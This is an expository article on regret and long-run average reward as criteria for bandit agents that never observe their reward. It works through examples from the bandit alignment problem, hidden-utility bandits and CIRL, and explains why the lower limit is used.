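# Regret and long-run average reward as performance criteria for agents that learn a hidden objective

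## An agent that never sees its reward

In the theory of decision making, a reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step of an agent's activity, and the agent does well when the total is large. Most of the theory assumes that the agent observes each number, as a gambler sees what a slot machine pays out. Many practical agents can't do this. A program that recommends research papers to a student can see which paper came up, but not how useful it was to the student. Such an agent has a *hidden objective*, which is a reward function that the agent does not know at the start and whose values it never observes. The agent can still learn about the objective indirectly, for instance by asking somebody, though asking counts against its performance.

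Researchers judge such agents by their regret over a fixed period or by their long-run average reward. Both criteria require a precise account of what the agent does, sees and earns, and the multi-armed bandit is the simplest model that provides one.

### The multi-armed bandit

William R. Thompson introduced bandit problems in 1933 with medical trials in mind, because he thought it cruel to run a trial to its end without shifting patients towards the drug that seemed to work. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*, the name comes from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush were studying animal learning and moved from mice in a T-shaped maze to people in front of a machine with two levers. The machine was called a "two-armed bandit", after the slang for a slot machine.

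At each step t = 0, 1, 2, … the agent takes an *action* Aₜ (it pulls one of the arms) and receives an *observation* Oₜ₊₁. Its *history* Hₜ is everything it has done and seen so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action for every possible history, including histories that never occur. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) writes this probability as π(a | h).

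In the Bernoulli bandit, arm k gives a reward of 1 with fixed probability φₖ and 0 otherwise, so φₖ is also the arm's expected reward. The agent does not know φₖ. A Bayesian agent starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of φₖ, and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a *posterior* as observations come in. If the prior is uniform (every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely), the posterior mean after s rewards of 1 and f rewards of 0 is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

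An agent choosing between arms should consider how uncertain its estimates are, as well as the expected rewards. In an example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), an agent has pulled two arms a thousand times each, receiving 600 and 400 payouts, and a third arm five times, receiving 2. The formula puts the expected rewards at about 0.60, 0.40 and 0.43, and an agent that considers only these values will probably pull the first arm forever. But five pulls provide little evidence, and the third arm still has a probability of about 0.18 of being the best. If enough steps remain, it is worth pulling the third arm more to find out. Bandit researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

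The *expected reward* of a policy at a given step is an average over everything uncertain at the outset: the random outcomes of the pulls, any randomisation inside the policy, and φ, weighted by the prior.

### Taking the reward away

In the Bernoulli bandit, the observation and the reward are the same number. Lu and colleagues separate them by treating reward as a function of history, action and observation, rather than as a special signal from the environment. In a conversation, for example, the agent observes a reply in words, and the reward depends on how good that reply is for the agent's purposes. Russo and colleagues make a similar distinction but assume that the agent knows the function that turns outcomes into rewards, so it can work out the reward from the outcome it sees. If the function contains a quantity that the agent does not know, the agent can observe outcomes indefinitely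 without being able to tell what reward any of them produced.

Lattimore and Szepesvári list the assumption that the reward is observed among the limitations of the bandit framework, and several models relax it. *Active Reinforcement Learning*, by Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), studies an agent that sees the reward of a step only if it incurs a query cost c > 0. The central difficulty is determining the long-term value of this information, and they report that computing it exactly is intractable even for bandits. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a separate process, the monitor, determines which rewards the agent sees, and some may never be visible. In both models the missing information is the reward itself, which the agent sometimes sees.

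### The bandit alignment problem

In *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) study an agent that never observes its reward but can, at a penalty, question a person whose preferences determine it. Their model, the *bandit alignment problem*, has two finite sets of actions, environment actions and *queries*. An environment action a returns an observation o with probability ρ_φ(o | a), where φ represents the unknown facts about the environment. A query a returns the person's answer o with probability ρ_θ(o | a), where θ represents the person's unknown preferences. The agent has a prior over both φ and θ. After each action, it earns an unobserved reward R(a, o, θ).

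The reward depends on a and o, which the agent sees, and on the hidden θ. It depends on φ only indirectly, because the environment determines which outcomes occur and the person's preferences determine their value. If φ and θ are independent under the prior, the agent learns only about φ from environment actions and only about θ from queries, but it generally needs some knowledge of both to choose the best action. Jeon and Van Roy recommend a negative reward for queries to reflect their real-world burden. In their main example this reward is a fixed number that the agent knows, so in practice only the reward for acting in the environment is hidden.

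The model is based on the *hidden-utility bandit*, which *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) introduced to study the somewhat different question of which of several human teachers a system should ask, and when. Each arm yields items of different types at fixed but unknown frequencies, and each type has a utility that the agent receives but does not observe. In the paper's smallest example, the agent pulls one arm and gets an apple, worth 8, then pulls another and gets a banana, worth 2, without seeing either value. It uses the third step to ask an expert which fruit is better instead of pulling an arm. The expert prefers apples, so the agent pulls the first arm from then on.

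Teachers can be wrong. In the journal version, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) give a teacher the probability

exp(βU(i)) / [exp(βU(i)) + exp(βU(j))]

of preferring item i to item j, where U is the utility and β measures the teacher's rationality. One of their examples is the paper recommender: applied papers are worth 8 to the student and theory papers 1, and the program may consult a professor with β = 50 or one with β = 0.01. By the formula, the professor with β = 50 ranks that pair correctly almost without fail, and the professor with β = 0.01 does so about 52% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin.

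Jeon and Van Roy drop the choice among teachers and allow any fixed relation between preferences and answers. They also replace the goal used by Freedman and colleagues, a discounted sum in which early steps count more than late ones, with long-run performance.

Jeon and Van Roy contrast their model with a better-known one, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). In the version that *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines, a human and a robot act side by side and both earn the human's reward, but only the human observes θ, the parameter that determines it. The robot's policy depends on past states and actions, never on past rewards, so its objective is hidden as well. However, the robot knows the probabilities with which one state follows another, because they are part of the game's description. Jeon and Van Roy stress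 this difference, arguing that no agent enters the real world with complete knowledge of it and that the people it serves lack that knowledge too. In their model, the agent does not know φ, and the person need not know it.

This is a fair reading of the CIRL definition. φ can't be made part of the state of the world, because both players observe the state, or part of θ, because the human would then know it. Jeon and Van Roy also object to CIRL's method. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (a planning problem in which part of the state is hidden), and Jeon and Van Roy think this steers people towards planning algorithms that do not scale. However, their bandit alignment problem leaves out CIRL's active human player, who may go out of their way to teach. The person in their model answers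 only when asked, with fixed probabilities.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is uniform on [0, 1]. A robot that knows nothing more should make 50 of each, which is worth 50 whatever θ is. A robot that knew θ would make only paperclips when θ exceeds 5/9, only staples when θ is below 4/9, and 50 of each otherwise. Averaged over θ, this is worth 610/9, or about 67.8. Learning θ is enough to achieve this gain because the robot already knows what its actions produce.

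### Two arms and two questions

Jeon and Van Roy's test case, the beta-Bernoulli bandit alignment problem, has N arms and N queries, one about each arm. The two-arm version is small enough to work out by hand.

Arm i shows 1 with probability φᵢ and 0 otherwise. The query about arm i costs 1 and draws the answer 1 with probability θᵢ and 0 otherwise. A pull that shows 1 earns θᵢ, and a pull that shows 0 earns 1 − θᵢ. All four parameters are uniform on [0, 1] and independent of one another (Jeon and Van Roy state the independence between arms and leave that between φ and θ implicit). The mean reward of arm i is therefore

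μᵢ = φᵢθᵢ + (1 − φᵢ)(1 − θᵢ).

θᵢ can be read as how much the person wants arm i to show 1, so an arm has a high mean reward when it tends to show what the person wants. An arm with φ = 0.9 has a mean reward of 0.74 if θ = 0.8 and 0.26 if θ = 0.2, but the agent sees the same thing in both cases, mostly ones. This reward function is artificial, and Jeon and Van Roy make no claim for it beyond the example.

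Now consider an agent that never asks. Nothing it observes depends on θ, so its posterior for θᵢ stays uniform, with mean 1/2, and stays independent of φᵢ. Let m be its posterior mean for φᵢ after some history. The expected reward of the next pull of arm i is then

m · 1/2 + (1 − m) · 1/2 = 1/2,

and m has dropped out. The agent may have pulled the arm twice or a million times, and it may prefer either arm for any reason it likes. An agent that never asks expects exactly 1/2 per step.

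The natural comparison is with the *informed optimum*, which knows all four parameters and pulls the arm with the higher mean at every step. It never asks, having nothing to learn. Its expected reward is the average of the larger of μ₁ and μ₂ over the prior, and a change of variables makes this manageable. Put x = 2φ − 1 and y = 2θ − 1, which are both uniform on [−1, 1]. Substitution gives

μ = 1/2 + xy/2,

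so it is enough to find the expected value of the larger of two independent copies of z = xy.

The sign of z is positive or negative with equal probability, independently of its size. The size w is the product of two independent uniform numbers on [0, 1], so its mean is 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, and the probability that w is at most c is c − c ln c. For two independent sizes, the larger has mean

1 − ∫₀¹ (c − c ln c)² dc = 1 − (1/3 + 2/9 + 2/27) = 10/27.

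The larger and the smaller together have mean 2 · 1/4 = 1/2, which leaves 1/2 − 10/27 = 7/54 for the smaller. The signs then give three cases:

- Both arms have positive z (probability 1/4), and the optimum takes the larger size, on average 10/27.
- Both have negative z (probability 1/4), and the optimum takes the lesser evil, on average −7/54.
- The signs differ (probability 1/2), and the optimum takes the positive one, on average 1/4.

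Their probability-weighted sum is 10/108 − 7/216 + 1/8 = 5/27. The informed optimum therefore has an expected reward of 1/2 + 5/54 = 16/27, or about 0.593, per step. The agent that never asks falls short of this by 5/54, or about 0.093.

Answers alone would not narrow this gap. The formula for μ treats φ and θ alike, so, unlike the robot with its paperclips, an agent that knew both θ's exactly but had learned nothing about φ would also expect 1/2 from its next pull. Neither pulling nor asking helps the agent until it has done both.

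### What doing well could mean

Whether the gap is worth closing depends on how many steps the agent has. Suppose that its first step is a query and the answer reveals all four parameters. Its total reward is then −1, while an agent that pulled blindly has an expected total of 1/2. The first agent makes up the difference of 3/2 at a rate of 5/54 per step, so it needs 17 more steps to pull ahead. Real answers are single zeros and ones, and the agent needs many of them. An opening query is therefore a waste if the agent has only ten steps, but over a million steps an agent that never queries forgoes a reward of more than 90,000.

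We can judge the agent by its regret or by its long-run average reward. Its *regret* is the total reward it has lost, compared with the informed optimum, after a fixed number of steps called the *horizon*. Every query adds to regret, as does every pull of the worse arm. Its *long-run average reward* is the reward per step that it sustains when the steps continue without end. Jeon and Van Roy name the long-run average as the agent's goal, then use regret to analyse how well particular agents do.

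## Regret over a finite horizon

Jeon and Van Roy define the regret of an agent with policy π at horizon T as

Regret(π, T) = Σ E_π[R* − Rₜ₊₁],

where the sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, …, T − 1. Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that the action at step t earns. The subscript on E_π means that π chooses the actions, and the expectation includes the prior over φ and θ. R* is the benchmark, the mean reward per step of the informed optimum:

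R* = maxₐ E[R(a, O, θ) | φ, θ].

In the benchmark formula, the paper prints "arg max", which denotes the best action rather than its reward, and conditions on θ alone. The omission of φ matters more. In the beta-Bernoulli problem, every arm has expected reward 1/2 given θ alone, so under the printed formula an agent that never asks would have no regret. The benchmark must condition on both θ and φ, as the paper's later definition of the optimal action does.

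Since R* is the same at every step, regret is T times the expected value of R*, minus the agent's expected total reward. The agent with the least regret at T is therefore also the agent with the largest expected total. The benchmark only supplies a zero point, but this helps in interpreting totals. In the two-arm problem, a total of 500,000 over a million steps is hard to judge without knowing that the informed optimum has an expected total of about 592,600.

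Regret can also be divided up by action. For bandits with visible rewards, Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, multiply each arm's gap (the best arm's mean minus that arm's mean) by the expected number of times the agent pulls it, and add up the results. In the bandit alignment problem, the sum also includes queries. A query earns −1 where the best arm would have earned R*, so it adds R* + 1 to regret. In the two-arm problem, this amount averages 43/27, or about 1.59. An agent that starts with ten queries therefore has a regret of about 16 before its first pull, whatever the answers were.

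### What the word leaves open

Researchers use "regret" for several quantities, only some of which are expectations. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, imagines a player who may toss either of two coins of unknown bias and earns a dollar for each head. He treats picking a coin at random and sticking to it as equivalent to alternating between the coins. If the coins land heads with probability 0.6 and 0.5, both players have an expected regret of $50 after 1,000 tosses. But the player who alternates tosses the worse coin exactly 500 times, while the player who sticks to one coin tosses the worse one either never or 1,000 times, and so loses either nothing or $100. Expected regret doesn't show this difference, which may matter a good deal to somebody who plays only once.

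*Realised* regret is calculated for a single run, without taking an expectation, and it too has two forms. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) uses the mean rewards of the arms actually pulled, so only the choice of arms affects the result. The other form uses the actual payouts, so luck affects it as well. A player who always tosses the better coin expects 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 15, and could easily finish 15 heads above or below the benchmark without making a mistake.

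Jeon and Van Roy average regret over the agent's prior on the unknown parameters, but a more cautious designer might look at the parameters for which the agent does worst. The worst case can distinguish agents that have the same average regret. Consider two agents in the two-arm alignment problem that never ask. One always pulls arm 1, and the other picks an arm at random each time. Averaged over the prior, both lose 5/54 per step. Now suppose that arm 1 always shows 1 and the person never wants it to, while arm 2 always shows 1 and the person always wants it to. The means are 0 and 1, so the agent that always pulls arm 1 loses 1 per step, while the random one loses only 1/2.

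Robbins asked for the "minimax" rule, which has the smallest worst-case loss after n tosses, but could not supply it. Lai and Robbins fix the parameters at arbitrary values and study regret as the number of steps grows, rather than averaging over the parameters or taking the worst case. Lai's *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* proposes rules that are optimal in the limit both on average over a prior and at fixed parameters, so these two approaches need not conflict.

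### Which benchmark?

In an ordinary bandit, the best fixed action, the best policy and the best long-run average are equivalent benchmarks. Pulling an arm doesn't change the rewards from later pulls, so an agent that knows which arm is best maximizes its expected reward by pulling it every time. The same is true of the bandit alignment problem.

It does make a difference once actions affect later rewards. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) describes a service station where each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service costs 50 cents per step and slow service costs nothing, but long service times hurt the station's reputation, so fewer customers come. Serving everybody fast gives the highest long-run average reward, 50 cents per step. An agent that estimates the arrival rate and assumes it will not change has no reason to pay for fast service.

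The disagreement can be calculated exactly for a simpler shop. At each step the shopkeeper works either carefully, at a cost of 0.5, or carelessly, at no cost. A customer who pays 1 always comes after a careful step and comes with probability 0.2 after a careless one. After the first step, a shopkeeper who is always careful earns 0.5 per step, and one who is always careless earns an average of 0.2.

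- The best long-run average is 0.5. Against this benchmark the careful shopkeeper has no regret, and the careless one loses 0.3 per step.
- Suppose instead that the benchmark is the best fixed action *for the customers who actually came*. Given those customers, carelessness would always have been cheaper. The careful shopkeeper now has a regret of 0.5 per step and the careless one has none.

The ranking reverses because the second benchmark depends on what the agent does. It holds the customers fixed, even though good work brought them in. Regret is the benchmark minus the shopkeeper's total, so if both shopkeepers had the same benchmark, the one who earned more would always have lower regret.

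The best policy for a finite horizon can also beat the best long-run average. On the last day of business, the careful shopkeeper can add 0.5 to the total by not being careful, since no later customer will notice. The shopkeeper's regret relative to the long-run average is then negative. Dai (2022) notes more generally, in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, that the best action may depend on the time left when the horizon is finite, while a policy that ignores the time can be optimal when the horizon is infinite.

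Dong and colleagues measure regret against the long-run average reward of a policy, but not always the best possible one. In a complex environment it could take forever to find out how good the best policy is, so they also allow comparison with a chosen reference policy, or with the best policy in a chosen class. An agent can then have low regret simply because the policies it is compared with perform poorly.

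### How fast regret grows

Over long horizons, how fast regret grows matters more than its size at any one T. Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than T, which means regret per step tends to zero. The table compares five rates.

| Regret | At T = 1,000,000 | Loss per step | Loss per step at T = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln T | about 14 | 0.000014 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| √T | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
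| T^(3/4) | about 31,600 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| T/ln T | about 72,400 | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| 0.093T | 93,000 | 0.093 | 0.093 |

The last row shows the agent that never asks in the two-arm alignment problem. Regret in every other row is sublinear, but that alone guarantees little over a finite horizon. After a million steps, an agent with a regret of T/ln T has still lost more than three quarters as much as the agent that never asks, and after a trillion steps it has lost more than a third as much.

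Theorems usually state these rates without their constants. For large T, O(√T) means at most some constant times √T, and Ω(T) means at least some constant times T. The constants can matter in practice. For example, a regret of 100√T is O(√T), but it exceeds a linear regret of 0.093T until T passes about 1.16 million.

### From loss per toss to the logarithm

Robbins measured a rule by its "asymptotic loss per toss", or long-run regret per step. He first tried tossing the same coin again after heads and switching to the other after tails. At worst this rule loses about 17.2 cents per toss, against 50 cents for picking a coin at random. In the worst case, one coin never lands heads and the other lands heads with probability 0.586. The player leaves the bad coin after a single toss and then stays with the good one for an average of 2.41 tosses. On average, then, one toss in 3.41 goes to the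 bad coin and loses 58.6 cents. These losses never stop, because the player remembers only the last toss. Chan and colleagues, who call the rule "win-stay-lose-shift", point out that its regret is linear.

Robbins then showed that a player with a longer memory can bring the loss per toss down to zero. The player tosses each coin at steps on a list fixed in advance, and at all other times tosses the coin with the better average so far. Each list must go on forever, so that both averages converge to the true values, and must become ever sparser, so that the share of scheduled tosses shrinks to zero. For example, the player could toss coin A at steps 1, 4, 9, 16, … and coin B at steps 2, 5, 10, 17, …, which takes up about 2,000 of the first million tosses. The proof works for any two sources of reward with finite means.

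This leaves open how sparse the lists should be. Lai and Robbins observe that the best choice depends on the unknown parameters, so the agent should let the data decide. They also found how much exploration no good agent can avoid. Consider any agent whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T (√T, T^0.1, T^0.01 and so on), whatever the parameters are. For large T, its regret is at least about

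ln T · Σ (μ* − μⱼ) / Iⱼ,

where the sum runs over the arms whose mean μⱼ is below the best mean μ*. Iⱼ measures how quickly pulls of arm j reveal that it is not as good as the best arm. For an arm that pays 1 with probability p, when the best does so with probability q,

I = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, I is about 0.0204. Over a million steps, the formula requires about 677 pulls of the worse arm, for a regret of about 68.

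The proof compares two worlds. In the first, arm 1 has mean 0.6 and arm 2 has mean 0.5. The second is the same except that arm 2's mean is just above 0.6, which makes it the best arm. Only pulls of arm 2 can help the agent distinguish the two worlds. After m such pulls in the first world, the results are typically about e^(mI) times as probable under the first world as under the second.

Suppose that in the first world the agent pulls arm 2 only half as often as the formula requires, so that m = ln T/(2I). The factor e^(mI) is then √T, so similar results occur in the second world with probability about 1/√T. When they do, the agent acts as it did in the first world and almost never pulls the best arm, so its regret is proportional to T. Its expected regret in the second world is therefore at least of the order of T/√T = √T. This is a power of T, which the condition on the agent rules out.

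The bound needs this condition, because an agent that always pulls arm 1 has no regret in the first world but linear regret in the second. Among agents that do well in every world, the bound is the best possible, because Lai and Robbins construct rules that reach it. Each rule tracks a leader, the arm with the highest average among those it has pulled often enough. It considers the arms in turn and pulls one in place of the leader only if an optimistic estimate of that arm's mean is at least as high as the leader's average. The optimistic estimate of an arm that is not being pulled rises slowly with time, so the rule returns to it at longer and longer intervals.

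Regret grows logarithmically when the agent has to pull inferior arms to learn which arm is best, but this growth disappears when the agent can get the evidence without those pulls. Chan and colleagues consider a robot that sees no rewards but can see which arm a person asks for at each step. If the person asks for each arm with a fixed probability, and for the best arm most often, the robot can pull the arm with the most requests so far. Its expected regret then stays below a fixed bound, however long the horizon. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and requests split 80 to 20, that bound is 0.5.

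The logarithmic bound does not specify how large T must be before it applies to a particular gap. If the arms have means 0.5 and 0.501, the formula gives a regret of about 6,900 at a million steps, although an agent that pulled the worse arm every time would have a regret of only 1,000. A million steps is too few to distinguish such arms reliably, so the bound does not yet apply. This is why the worst-case regret in a Bernoulli bandit grows as √T even for the best agents. At each horizon T, there are arms with means about 1/√T apart that the agent cannot reliably distinguish in time, and pulling the worse one for a large share of the steps gives a regret on the order of √T.

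### Agents that know the horizon

Robbins's lists and the rule of Lai and Robbins do not depend on the horizon T, but an agent that knows T can plan its exploration around it. Suppose that two coins land heads with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and that an agent tosses each 500 times and then commits to the one that did better. The test adds 50 to its expected regret, and the agent commits to the wrong coin with probability about 0.0007. The risk of that mistake adds about 70 to its expected regret over a million steps, which is tolerable, but about 70,000 over a billion. A designer who expected a billion steps would have the agent toss each coin 2,000 times instead. The test would then add 200, and the risk of a mistake would add almost nothing.

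If the designer lengthens the test in this way for each new T, regret grows slowly with the horizon. However, each of these agents has linear regret if it runs past the horizon it was built for. A bound on regret at horizon T may therefore describe a series of different agents, none of which has sublinear regret by itself.

An *anytime agent* is a single policy that must do well at every horizon T without being told T. Dong and colleagues require this of their agent, which faces one endless stream of experience. In the bandit alignment problem, an agent that knew T would never ask a question at the last step, because it could not use the answer. An anytime agent can't follow this rule because it doesn't know which step is last. Designers often turn a known-horizon agent into an anytime one by restarting it with increasingly long horizons, but *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can’t* finds that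 preserving logarithmic and √T regret guarantees may require two different restart schedules.

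## Long-run average reward and why it uses a lower limit

Regret has a separate value at every horizon, whereas long-run average reward describes an agent's endless activity with a single number. Jeon and Van Roy define it as

liminf (1/T) Σ E_π[Rₜ₊₁] as T → ∞,

with the sum and the expectation taken as in the definition of regret. The expression after "liminf" is the agent's expected reward per step over the first T steps, or its *running average*.

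In the two-arm alignment problem, an agent that never asks has a running average of 1/2 at every T, so its long-run average reward is 1/2. Suppose another agent spends its first ten steps on queries and then earns the informed optimum's 16/27 per step. Its running average is about 0.43 at T = 100 and 0.591 at T = 10,000, and it tends to 16/27. Both running averages converge, so an ordinary limit is enough for these agents. The lower limit, or liminf, is needed for agents whose running average does not converge.

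### Lower and upper limits

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for each step T there is a largest number that none of the running averages from T onwards falls below. A later T excludes some of these averages, so this number can only rise or stay the same as T increases. It can't exceed 1, so it converges to a value called the *lower limit*. The *upper limit* is defined in the same way from the smallest number that none of the averages exceeds, which can only fall or stay the same.

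Both limits therefore exist for every bounded sequence, even one that does not converge. They are the smallest and largest values that the sequence comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. A sequence has an ordinary limit exactly when the two are equal (*Mathematical Foundations of Probability Theory*, 2018).

### An agent whose average never settles

In one two-armed bandit, the first arm always gives a reward of 1 and the second always gives 0. If an agent pulls the first arm once, the second twice, the first four times, the second eight times, and so on, its average reward has no limit. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) uses this schedule as an example.

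Reward phases alternate with idle phases, and each phase is twice as long as the one before it. The agent has therefore earned reward on exactly one third of all steps at the end of each idle phase, and on close to two thirds at the end of each reward phase. The running average keeps swinging between these values, with a lower limit of 1/3 and an upper limit of 2/3. Someone who evaluated the agent over 524,287 steps would measure an average of 0.67, but continuing for another 524,288 steps would lower it to 0.33.

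Learning agents can behave like this without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent in the two-arm alignment problem restarts its learning at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and spends the first tenth of each period on queries. Suppose also, generously, that it earns 16/27 on every other step. Once the periods are long, its running average is about 0.43 at the end of each period and drops to about 0.30 by the end of the next round of queries.

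The average reward can swing as widely as the rewards allow. *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits* (Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, 2013) uses phases with factorial lengths (1, 2, 6, 24, 120, ...), starting with an idle phase. The table compares the two schedules.

| End of phase | Doubling: steps so far | Doubling: average | Factorial: steps so far | Factorial: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
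| 5 | 31 | 0.68 | 153 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 63 | 0.33 | 873 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 127 | 0.67 | 5,913 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 255 | 0.33 | 46,233 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 511 | 0.67 | 409,113 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.33 | 4,037,913 | 0.91 |

The nth factorial phase is n times as long as the one before, so the ratio of its length to the combined length of all earlier phases grows without bound. The running average therefore has a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1.

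### Why the lower limit?

The factorial agent scores 1 under the upper limit, the same as an agent that pulls the rewarding arm at every step, but 0 under the lower limit, the same as an agent that never pulls that arm.

Neither the lower limit nor the upper limit describes the agent fully, but the lower limit provides a guarantee. If an agent's lower limit is 0.5, then after some point its running average never again falls below 0.49, and after some later point it never again falls below 0.499. An upper limit of 0.5 means only that the average keeps returning close to 0.5, perhaps at longer and longer intervals. *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* (2008) says that a decision maker can "guarantee" a payoff x if some course of action has average payoffs with a lower limit of at least x.

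A guarantee suits an anytime agent, which does not control when someone will stop it or evaluate its work. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adopts the same criterion because averages may oscillate, and describes it as a kind of "worst-case" long-run average. The worst case is over horizons, not over the unknown φ and θ.

If an agent earns rewards from two jobs, the lower limit of its total average reward is at least the sum of the two jobs' lower limits, so adding lower limits also doesn't overstate what the agent earns. Adding upper limits can, because the upper limit of the total is at most the sum of the two upper limits. Suppose one job gives a reward of 1 on the factorial schedule and the other gives a reward of 1 exactly when the first does not. Each job's average reward has an upper limit of 1, so the sum is 2, but the agent earns exactly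 1 at every step.

The upper limit is an optimistic criterion that suits a person who can watch the running average and stop the agent at a peak. With the factorial agent, this person could stop after phase 10 with an average of 0.91 or after phase 12 with 0.92. But this requires seeing the rewards and controlling the stopping time, and an agent with a hidden objective does not see its rewards. The upper limit is more useful for proving impossibility results. If no policy's upper limit exceeds some value, then no policy can keep its running average above that value by any fixed margin, or even return there infinitely often.

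Much of the literature minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, and this change of sign swaps the two limits. The cautious criterion for costs is the upper limit, which Yu (2019) uses in *On Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces and an Average Cost Criterion*. In *Solution to the Optimality Equation in a Class of Markov Decision Chains*, Cavazos-Cadena calls it "more appealing" to minimise the smallest limit point of the average cost than the largest. Cavazos-Cadena therefore prefers the lower limit, which is the optimistic criterion for costs.

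### When an ordinary limit exists

In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the agent sees the current state at each step and chooses an action. The state and action alone determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state. A *finite* MDP has finitely many states and actions. A *stationary* policy applies the same rule at every step, and that rule depends only on the current state.

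The shop from the discussion of benchmarks is a finite MDP with two states, one for when the shopkeeper's last step was careful and one for when it was careless. Under one stationary policy, the shopkeeper is careless after a careful step and careful after a careless one. A careless step has an expected reward of 1, because a customer always comes and careless work subtracts nothing from the reward. A careful step has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The expected reward alternates between these values forever, but the running average converges to 0.35.

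The same happens for every stationary policy in a finite MDP. The process eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it keeps revisiting each of them. Whenever it returns to a particular state in the group, the probabilities of what follows are the same. The returns therefore divide the run into statistically alike rounds, and the average over many rounds converges. If there are several such groups, which one the process enters may be random, but the expected average still converges. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) consider only stationary policies in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, so they can define average reward with an ordinary limit.

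A learning agent does not follow a stationary policy. A bandit has a single state, so an agent with a stationary policy pulls each arm with a fixed probability, whatever it observes. Bishop and colleagues point out that the limit can fail to exist even with one state and two actions. If the actions give rewards of 1 and 0, a policy that changes over time can produce any sequence of expected rewards between 0 and 1, including the factorial sequence.

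If we count the agent's history as part of the state to restore stationarity, the process has infinitely many states and never revisits any of them, because the history grows at every step. Bishop and colleagues give an extreme example, a process that moves from state 0 to state 1 to state 2 and so on, with only one action available. Its only policy is stationary, yet the rewards can follow any bounded sequence.

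The running average reward of many learning agents converges, for example when an agent explores less and less and settles on one arm. But a criterion for comparing all agents must give each one a value, and the lower limit does so without any assumption about how they behave.

### The best achievable average

Choosing the lower or the upper limit can greatly change an agent's score, but it often doesn't change the best score that any agent can achieve. In *An expected average reward criterion*, Bierth proves that for processes with finitely many states and bounded rewards, the best achievable value is the same for both limits, and taking the expectation before or after the limit doesn't change it either.

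In the simplest case, some stationary policy is best. Its running average reward converges to a value v, so its lower and upper limits are both v. If no other policy's upper limit exceeds v, then v is the best value under both criteria.

With infinitely many states, the best value can depend on whether we use the lower or the upper limit. Suppose the rewards in the process that only moves forward follow the factorial schedule. There is only one policy, so the best value is that policy's value, which is 0 by the lower limit and 1 by the upper.

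Cavazos-Cadena shows that the values still coincide for a class of processes with countably many states, under two main conditions. First, the cost must exceed any given number in all but finitely many states, so a policy that keeps moving to new states incurs ever higher costs. Second, some stationary policy with finite average cost must let the process get from any state to any other and settle into stable long-run frequencies. Queueing models often satisfy these conditions, with the length of the queue as the state and a cost that rises with it.

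The bandit alignment problem needs a separate argument because the agent does not know the problem's probabilities. In the two-arm version, no agent's running average can exceed 16/27, the informed optimum's expected reward, so no agent's upper limit can either. If an agent uses Robbins's increasingly sparse lists to schedule queries as well as pulls, its estimates of all four parameters converge to the true values, and its running average tends to 16/27, the best value by either limit.

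These results do not show how good a given agent is. When the best values coincide, any agent that is best by the lower limit is also best by the upper limit, but an agent that is best by the upper limit may not be best by the lower. The factorial agent, for example, achieves the best possible upper limit and the worst possible lower limit. A designer who maximised the upper limit would therefore have no reason to prefer an agent that always pulls the rewarding arm over the factorial agent.

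### Expected averages and single runs

Jeon and Van Roy take the expectation of the average reward first and then the lower limit. *Pathwise uniform value in gambling houses and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Venel and Ziliotto, 2015) uses the *pathwise* version, which takes the lower limit of the average reward in each run and then the expectation.

Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin before it starts. If the coin lands heads, the agent follows the factorial schedule. If it lands tails, the agent follows the mirror image, pulling the rewarding arm exactly when the original schedule would not. The expected reward at each step is 1/2, so the running average of expected reward is 1/2 at every T, and so is its lower limit. But under either schedule, the running average of the actual rewards comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. Its lower limit is therefore 0 in every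 run, so the pathwise value is 0.

For bounded rewards, the pathwise value is never higher than the lower limit of the expected average, by Fatou's lemma. The inequality is reversed for upper limits. For example, the average reward of the agent with the coin has an upper limit of 1 in every run, although its expected average never rises above 1/2.

This gap appears only if the phases keep growing. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) gives a simpler example that uses the rewards themselves rather than their averages. It has two equally likely runs, 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The upper limit of the rewards is 1 in each run, but the expected reward at every step is 1/2. Averaging over time removes this difference, because the average in both runs converges to 1/2.

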